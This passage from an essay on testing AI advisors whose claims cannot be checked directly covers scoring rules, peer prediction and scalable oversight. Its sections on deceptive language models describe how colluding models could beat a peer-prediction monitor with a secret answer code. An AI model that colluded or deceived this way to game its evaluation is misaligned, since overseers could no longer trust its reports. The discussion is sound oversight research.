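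The overseer also doesn't have to plan the whole test in advance. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day whether to forecast rain or temperature. A sceptic can still bet against each forecast and carry the winnings forward. An overseer testing an advisor on dams could likewise add questions about inspections or seepage as they come up, provided the advisor and the reference predictor both fix their forecasts before the answer is known.

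However, testing many advisors and reporting only the best result is not legitimate. An overseer who bets $1 on each of 20 advisors has risked $20. If one bet grows to $20 and the others lose everything, the overseer has only broken even, and the result is no evidence against the reference predictor.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Events carry most of the information in these tests, but examining only the events can mislead. Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this using a simulation of 10,000 observations. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster always gives the overall average, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, which is about two and a half times the standard deviation of the observations.

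| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all observations | Mean squared error, largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who adds a constant to every forecast, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest observations. Most of those observations are large partly because the unpredictable part happened to be high, which no forecaster could have known. The added constant offsets this in the selected cases but makes the forecasts less accurate elsewhere.

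Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. It is worse with yes-or-no events. If an overseer scores forecasts only in years when a dam fails, an advisor that gives every dam a 100% chance of failing every year gets a perfect score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that such a forecaster isn't penalized for exaggerating, because nobody evaluates the forecast when no disaster happens.

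Public judgement often works this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and the supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015.

Scoring the non-events penalizes an advisor that exaggerates risk. In the 1% and 3% case with 230 questions, the correct advisor gains 7.7 in log likelihood from the seven events and loses 4.6 on the 223 non-events. An advisor that always said 50% would gain 27 from the same events and lose 152 on the non-events.

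An overseer who wants to concentrate on dangerous cases can select them by forecast, for example by examining every dam that either forecaster gave at least a 1% chance of failure, whether or not it failed. Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that give extra weight to extreme values without rewarding exaggeration. But in their simulations, tests with these weighted scores generally did no better than tests with ordinary ones. When they compared a correct distribution with a wrong one, with only five observations expected in the extreme region, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio for the whole record.

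The dilemma is weaker when events are highly predictable. When the simulation has little randomness, the perfect forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes. Dam failures and financial crises are probably not that predictable.

### Testing on substitute questions

When the important outcomes are too rare or too far off, an overseer can test the advisor on easier questions and assume that its skill carries over, but this assumption limits what the test can establish. Suppose the overseer starts with even odds and the near-term questions give a likelihood ratio of 20 in the advisor's favor. The advisor is then about 95% likely to be the better forecaster on such questions. If the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that this skill extends to distant questions, the probability that the advisor is better on near-term questions and that its skill carries over is about 48%. Testing it on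 more near-term questions cannot raise that figure above 50%.

Roger Cooke's classical model, a method for combining expert judgements, explicitly uses substitute questions. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many seed questions, about 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

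Cooke measures the mismatch between these shares and the observed ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least as large a mismatch by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss four true values, two on each side, scores about 0.10, and one whose ranges miss six, three on each side, scores about 0.002. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

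Ten seed questions can reveal severe overconfidence, but not a modest difference in skill. An analyst can check whether weights based on half the seed questions improve the answers to the other half, but this only tests whether skill carries over from one seed question to another.

It helps to ask experts about quantities they know well. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a Dutch study, based on a protocol by Cooke and Goossens, of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing. The experts couldn't reasonably estimate the coefficients of the researchers' model, so the researchers asked them about more familiar quantities and worked out the coefficients from their answers.

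For an AI advisor, the seed questions also need answers that were not in its training data, such as unpublished measurements.

### From ordinary weather to record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts are an unusually good way to check whether skill extends to extremes, because a single year contains hundreds of thousands of local records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models had lower average errors than HRES, but HRES did better on the records of 2020, including 162,751 heat records, at almost every forecasting range. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their errors were larger when the temperature beat the old record by more.

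Two papers from October 2026 dispute this apparent failure to carry over. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that these AI models learned to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single simulation, so it can reach extremes that an average smooths away. Selecting cases in which a record occurred favours HRES for the same reason that it favours the extremist.

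Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, not the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But repeating the comparison this way doesn't remove the difference between predicting an average and simulating one possible outcome. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated forecasts from HRES and three AI models in the same way and found that the AI forecasts were mostly more informative about extremes.

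Wessel and colleagues instead compared probability forecasts from two AI systems with those from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting points. For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems had Brier skill scores of 0.24 and 0.21 relative to the ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems.

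Even here, the result depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions of the weather in 2022, one with 795,818 heat records and the other with 622,799. Only 317,268 records appear in both. On the second, the AI systems' three-day forecasts of records had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble's. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems did better again, though by a smaller margin of 7% to 10%.

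*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI systems with a physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind. All four beat the ensemble on temperature records, and their advantage for heat generally grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. The wind results were less consistent. Two systems were about 19% worse than the ensemble on wind in general but better on wind records two days ahead, so choosing a forecaster by its general wind results would have meant choosing the wrong one for those records.

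The data set contains much less evidence about the most extreme heat than its size suggests. Only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Three of the four AI systems did worse than the ensemble on those 28 cases but won overall because they raised fewer false alarms. The ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so we would expect it to score better on the actual events (the forecaster's dilemma). Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it doesn't show that the AI systems are better at recognising the worst heatwaves in advance.

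### From near to distant outcomes

The AI systems' lead also shrank in longer-range forecasts. On heat records, Van Velthoven and colleagues measured an improvement over the physics-based ensemble of 18% to 34% at two days and 2% to 10% at ten days. An overseer can check for this trend in any set of forecasts by calculating the advisor's lead separately for each time span. If the lead has nearly disappeared in one-year forecasts, it is a poor reason to rely on the advisor's forecasts for the next decade.

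There is much less evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how high people thought the long-term risks were, so an overseer can't use the short-range scores to decide between the optimists and the pessimists. Short-range accuracy may still predict long-range accuracy, but nobody can check this until the long-range answers are known.

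The scores may also have been too close together to conclude much from. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. The institute says the formula did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events, which didn't happen.

The two groups differed more on AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities across the four questions favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four questions depended on how fast AI would improve, and if they amount to one question, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

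Superforecasters later repeated this mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

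AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Still, the superforecasters' skill on geopolitical questions did not carry over to predicting how fast AI would progress.

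Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that quickly resolved questions may have little to do with the long-run risk, while the relevant ones can take decades to resolve. They recommend clusters of early-warning indicators, each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others. They also suggest using simulated worlds to practice judging probabilities below 1%, where real feedback is scarce.

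Indicators can give the overseer a verdict sooner, but they can add only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose the advisor gives a distant catastrophe a 30% chance, the reference gives it 3%, and both agree on how likely each warning sign is if the catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. If the overseer could see the outcome itself, the likelihood ratio would be 30/3 = 10 if the catastrophe happened and 70/97, or about 0.72, if it didn't. No number of warning signs can move the ratio outside that range. To reach a ratio of 20, the two forecasters would also have to disagree about what the warning signs mean, or about other events whose outcomes the overseer can see.

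## Scoring an advisor against its peers when no outcome arrives

For some questions, the overseer can't see any relevant outcome, such as questions about the next century or about what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. Several scoring methods instead compare the advisor's forecasts with those of other forecasters. These methods can reward honesty and effort, but they have trouble scoring an advisor that knows something its peers don't.

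### An adjusted crowd forecast

A *proxy scoring rule* scores a forecast by its distance from a stand-in probability, usually calculated from a crowd's forecasts. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) use the squared difference, as in the Brier score. They prove that honesty is the best strategy exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that its average value equals the true probability, whatever that probability is.

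Suppose the true probability is 70% and the stand-in is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.01 either way (lower is better). One who says 90% scores 0.09 or 0.01, an average of 0.05. The gap of 0.04 is the same gap that the overseer would expect from Brier scores with real outcomes. In general, the expected proxy score is

(forecast − true probability)² + variance of the stand-in,

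and the second part is the same for everyone.

A plain average of the crowd's forecasts is usually too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances, and two people each see one private toss. Someone who sees heads should forecast 68% for the next toss. If both say 68%, they have seen two heads between them, and the right forecast is 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average m away from 50% with the formula

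m²/(m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 60% into 69% and 70% into 84%.

A test of the method used 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The task was to identify the better forecaster in pairs who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better, probably because a yes-or-no outcome is a noisier measure than a probability.

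The method performs well for one that uses no outcomes, but it depends on the crowd being roughly right. If the true probability is 90% and the crowd forecast standing in for the outcome is 70%, an informed advisor that says 90% scores 0.04, while one that copies the crowd scores a perfect 0.

### A noisy stand-in with known error rates

Sometimes the overseer has a yes-or-no signal that is often wrong but whose error rates are known, such as a cheap inspection for a hidden defect. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for the errors. Let e₁ be the chance that the signal misses a real defect and e₀ the chance of a false alarm. Let S(yes) and S(no) be the scores that the forecast would get if the truth were yes or no. The *surrogate score* is

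[(1 − e₀) × S(yes) − e₁ × S(no)]/(1 − e₁ − e₀) if the signal says yes, and

[(1 − e₁) × S(no) − e₀ × S(yes)]/(1 − e₁ − e₀) if it says no.

Suppose the inspection misses 20% of defects and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound dams. An advisor that gives a defect an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the dam has a defect and 0.64 if it doesn't. Its surrogate score is −0.13 if the inspection finds a defect and 0.73 if it doesn't. If the dam has a defect, the surrogate score averages 0.8 × (−0.13) + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.04, the same as the Brier score. If the dam is sound, it averages 0.64, which also matches the Brier score.

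Surrogate scores are noisier than true scores. In the example, the two possible surrogate scores are 0.86 apart, while the true scores are 0.60 apart. If the error rates were 40% and 50%, the surrogate scores would be 6 apart, and the overseer would need far more questions. If the error rates added up to 100%, the signal would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

Where no such inspection exists, Liu and Chen use the report of a randomly chosen peer as the signal and estimate its error rates from how often peers agree. Let π be the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Then

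- one peer says yes with probability π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀
- two peers both say yes with probability π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²
- three peers all say yes with probability π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The overseer can measure all three from the reports and solve for π, e₁ and e₀, but must also know whether yes or no is the more common true answer. Otherwise, the overseer could not distinguish honest peers from peers who all say the opposite of what they think in a world where every true answer is reversed.

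The squares and cubes are correct only if peers make their mistakes independently, given the true answer. If the peers were three copies of one model that always agreed, all three would answer yes together exactly as often as any one of them did, and the equations would give error rates of zero however often the copies were wrong.

Peer scores seem to work reasonably well with human crowds. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five of them, including proxy and surrogate scores, to pick the best forecasters in 14 data sets without using any outcomes. Averaging the forecasts of the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more) was more accurate than four standard ways of combining the whole crowd's forecasts. The choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

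### Predicting what another skilled group will say

In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters predict the forecasts of another skilled group, and the closest predictions win. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) first tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, the researchers asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Participants gave a central forecast and four other percentiles for each quantity. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in how prizes were awarded. In the first group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In the second, the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers chose the winners at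 random.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are standardised so that the group whose prizes were drawn by lot has a mean of zero, and lower is better. On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring (p = 0.001). On all percentiles, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03). People in the two scored groups spent about the same time on the survey.

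However, the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so the participants were trying to match a panel that had good reason to be accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when nobody expects an outcome.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also predicted the number of deaths if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. The researchers paid each forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

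The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Later research partly supports the ranking. For example, it also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings. But the teams ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found weak evidence for such orders. The order the teams considered was stricter than most real ones, though.

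The forecasts of total deaths show why agreement should not be treated as accuracy. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States recorded just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a forecaster for staying near the group's forecasts and penalised one who correctly predicted many more deaths.

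Karger and colleagues also explain how forecasters might agree without doing any work. Suppose three people predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. If two of them say zero, the third loses the prize by saying anything else. Their remedy is to include at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious, so that the others have to work out what a careful forecaster would say. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

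### The better informed can predict the less informed

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a coin with a radius of 1 rotates as it rolls once around a coin with a radius of 3. The answer is four, because going around the circle adds one rotation to the three given by the ratio of the radii. Most people say three. The question appeared in 1982 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the people who set it also got it wrong.

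An overseer can also ask everyone to guess what most others will answer. People who know the answer is four can often guess that others will say three, while people who believe it is three usually expect others to agree. An overseer who can't solve the puzzle could therefore look for someone who can predict the others' answers but whose own answer the others can't predict.

This simple test is easy to cheat. If the overseer rewards an advisor for predicting its peers and for being hard to predict, the advisor can predict its peers honestly but answer the question at random. Its peers can't predict a random answer, so the advisor will look better informed without revealing anything about the question.

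To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues have a third party predict a peer's answer from the advisor's answer, instead of asking the advisor for a separate prediction. The advisor's reward depends on how much its answer improves that prediction, so a random answer earns nothing.

### Source, target and predicting model

Each round of the resulting method has three roles. The *source* is the model under evaluation, the *target* is another model that has answered the same question, and the *predicting model*, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, predicts the target's answer. It does this twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

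ln P(target's answer given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the predicting model. Higher is better. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier tests, but the event is now what a peer says instead of what happens in the world.

Suppose the question is whether a dam has a hidden defect. Before it receives the source's answer, the predicting model assigns a 50% probability to the target answering yes and 50% to it answering no. It also assigns an 80% probability to the source and target agreeing.

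| Source | Target | Probability before | Probability after | Source's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| No | No | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

If an honest source agrees with the target 80% of the time, its average score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. A source that answers at random agrees half the time and averages −0.22. One that always says the opposite of what it believes averages −0.64.

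Each model serves as both source and target, paired with every other model and every predicting model. Models aren't told which role their answer will play, so they have no incentive to answer carelessly as the target. The method can also reward the predicting model with a logarithmic score for its two predictions, to encourage honesty.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by lying if everyone else is honest. When everyone is honest, the source's average score against a target is the *mutual information* between their answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information about the target, so it can't raise that average. For the same reason, no other equilibrium in the proof gives any model a higher expected score than the honest one.

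Models can score just as well in another equilibrium, though. If every model gives the opposite of the answer it believes and the predicting model accounts for this, their answers predict each other as well as before. Liu and Chen also note that, in experiments with people, groups settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely and how they are related (a *shared prior*). Models with different training data won't meet this condition exactly. A second theorem allows different priors if they come independently from the same population and there are enough models, but the number required can be large. Suppose one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), the models' priors also differ by at most that factor, and there are four possible answers.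 To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predicting models. Most of the experiments used a handful of participants and a single predicting model, so their results must be judged without this guarantee.

### Experiments with models from 135 million to 405 billion parameters

To calculate the score, Qiu and colleagues showed the predicting model three earlier questions with both models' answers. They then gave it the new question, with or without the source's answer, and measured the probability it assigned to the full text of the target's answer. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to check the results.

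The main training experiment used a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had first been trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer scores over answers with low ones reversed most of that loss. The predicting model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it was helping to train. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge was less effective, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. However, the answers came from four copies of the 8B model, and only one was told to deceive, so the majority was honest from the start.

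The researchers also used the score to evaluate models without training them. With a 7B predicting model, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which scored higher than those with 8 billion. Across subjects, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that less accurate answers tended to get higher scores.

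The most surprising result is that peer prediction worked better as the models became larger relative to their evaluator. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers, then checked how well the scores separated the two. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predicting model, while AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction also improved with the size gap with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

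Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predicting model to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so a witness makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage.

The trend has exceptions. A predicting model with 0.36 billion parameters gave the higher score to the honest copy of a 3B model on 80% of questions, but a 3B predicting model gave the higher score to the honest copy of a 7B model on only 44%, which is worse than chance.

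Deliberate lies are also easier to detect than honest mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers measured how strongly each answer's score correlated with whether the answer was correct. The participants were models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of evaluator | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
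| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The low numbers are partly due to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact. But with the two largest predicting models, correct answers tended to get lower peer scores than wrong ones. The researchers advise choosing the predicting model by testing several on questions with known answers. This uses outcomes again, as with seed questions, and the overseer has to assume that the chosen model also works on questions nobody can check.

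### When only the advisor knows

An advisor earns nothing for information that doesn't help predict what its peers say. Suppose it has read a dam's seepage records and its peers know only the dam's age. If it reports a serious leak, that won't help predict the peers' answers. If the predicting model uses the report to predict that the peers will also express concern, the advisor will lose points even though its report is correct.

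The usual reply is to make the group so large and varied that the advisor can never be sure it alone knows something. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, all of them will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But if each has a 0.1% chance, all 50 will miss it 95% of the time. An overseer would hope to get knowledge from a very capable AI that other forecasters can't find. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues call this reply a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

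It may work better to let a peer learn what the advisor knows. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people report their forecasts one after another. After each report, the market has some chance of ending, and it pays all but a few participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and so has more information, which makes the final forecast a reasonable stand-in for the truth. An AI advisor could similarly show the seepage records to the next forecaster, who would then become more worried too.

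Scoring an advisor by later forecasts requires the later forecaster to recognise good evidence. If a persuasive but false argument moves those forecasts just as much, the advisor gets the same reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also questions ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price, comparing them to a bubble with no underlying value. One market on whether published studies would replicate did pay out at its final price, because the replications took too long. But its traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so it isn't evidence that such markets work.

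### Agreement on the wrong thing

Peers can also predict each other well because they all notice some feature other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this problem in related methods that look for patterns in a single model's judgements without using correct answers. They tested the methods on public statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the model was instructed to judge accuracy, because leaning was more prominent to the model. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

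*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example. The researchers decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method, which looks for labels that predict each other, did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun and the search couldn't provide one.

Qiu and colleagues score complete answers of 300 to 1,000 words, so a source could also earn points by revealing a peer's likely wording or format. Their results in mathematics suggest that this effect doesn't always outweigh the content. In general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy, something other than correctness must have made the answers predictable.

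### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models and measured how often they share errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors may therefore become a bigger problem as models improve.

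*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often rejected a correct answer. A peer score would also tend to penalize correct answers, because when most peers share a mistake, a source that repeats it predicts their answers better than a source that corrects it.

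Forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew the true probability of every event would make identical errors, with a correlation of 1.

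The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so chance probably contributed no more than that to the models' scores. The three models averaged about 0.175, so if chance were all that their errors had in common, the correlation would be around 0.5 at most. The models therefore seem to have shared errors beyond chance, but some of these may only reflect the same missing information, since the models had no access to the news.

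Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 improved the combined forecast more than its own accuracy would suggest, because its forecasts were less like the others'. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models giving trading signals agreed even though each was asked separately and couldn't communicate with the others.

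An overseer can choose peers with different developers and training data, and can measure their shared errors on questions with known answers. Including human forecasters would probably help more, as Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides. But people and models also share some misconceptions, because models learned from human writing.

### Peers that collude

Models can also coordinate on purpose. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models that contained one, two or three deceivers. With a 7B predicting model, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36B predicting model, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. A weak predicting model thus gave some protection against a dishonest majority, but the deceivers in these tests were following similar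 instructions and weren't working out a joint strategy.

Models that did so could beat honest ones by a wide margin. Suppose two of them answer yes or no according to a secret code based on the wording of the question. The predicting model can't work out the code, but it learns from earlier examples that the two always agree. Each then scores ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69 per question as the source, compared with 0.19 for the honest source in the table, even though their answers contain no information about the dam. The equilibrium theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies in which a model's answer depends on what it privately believes. The smaller the predicting model, the easier it is to find a code it can't work out.

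Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team members anonymous and scoring each person against randomly chosen members of several other teams, which makes it harder for people to coordinate in advance. These measures are less useful against copies of one AI model, which don't need to coordinate in advance. Qiu and colleagues hope that a large, diverse group will make collusion harder, but they list collusion as an unsolved problem.

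### More than each peer, but not more than all of them

If the peers are honest and don't share too many errors, a peer score can show that an advisor knows more than any one of them. Suppose one peer has the dam's inspection reports, another has its drawings and a third has its repair history. An advisor that has all three, and sets them out in its answer, can help a predicting model anticipate every peer's answer. Each peer can help only as far as its evidence overlaps with the others', so the advisor should get the highest score.

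The score can't show that the advisor knows more than all its peers together. Suppose two advisors both have all the peers' evidence. One also has seepage records that no peer has seen and that are unrelated to that evidence. The other adds an invented seepage figure, drawn at random from the range found at real dams. Both advisors will predict the peers equally well, and the peers will be equally unable to predict either of them. The pattern of reports is the same in both cases, so the overseer can't work out from the reports alone which advisor has the real records.

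The overseer can tell them apart only with evidence from outside the group's reports, such as a measurement at the dam. Peer scores can help the overseer decide where to measure. If the advisor agrees with its peers about 350 dams and strongly disagrees about ten, the overseer should send the inspectors to those ten first.

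## How reference tests relate to scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors can't judge unaided. Reference tests and peer prediction are both methods of doing this. Four other proposals differ in what they need from the overseer and in what a good result means.

| Method | What it needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reference test | Outcomes, and forecasts from a reference | The advisor predicted better than the reference on the scored questions |
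| Consistency checks | Several logically related questions | The overseer found no contradictions |
| Debate | Two AI systems, and a judge who can settle small points | The winning answer survived an opponent's attacks |
| Training on weak supervision | Labels from a weaker supervisor | The model learned from the labels, perhaps including their mistakes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Access to the model's internal activity | Some internal signal behaves as a record of the truth would |

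### Contradictions between forecasts

A forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The overseer asks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the forecasts fit that relation. A violation proves that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one, before the outcome is known.

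They tried four checks on two OpenAI models, using 380 forecasting questions and their variants. The table shows the share of cases with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts of running totals and sports records move in only one direction over time | 42% | 16% |
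| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first check fell to 3%, but those of the rewording check rose to 17%. Reducing one kind of contradiction therefore didn't make the model more consistent in general.

An advisor can fail such checks and still know far more than the reference. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns can't affect who is winning, yet doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. An overseer who rejected the program for this and went back to a human player's judgement would be worse off.

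### Measuring a contradiction by betting

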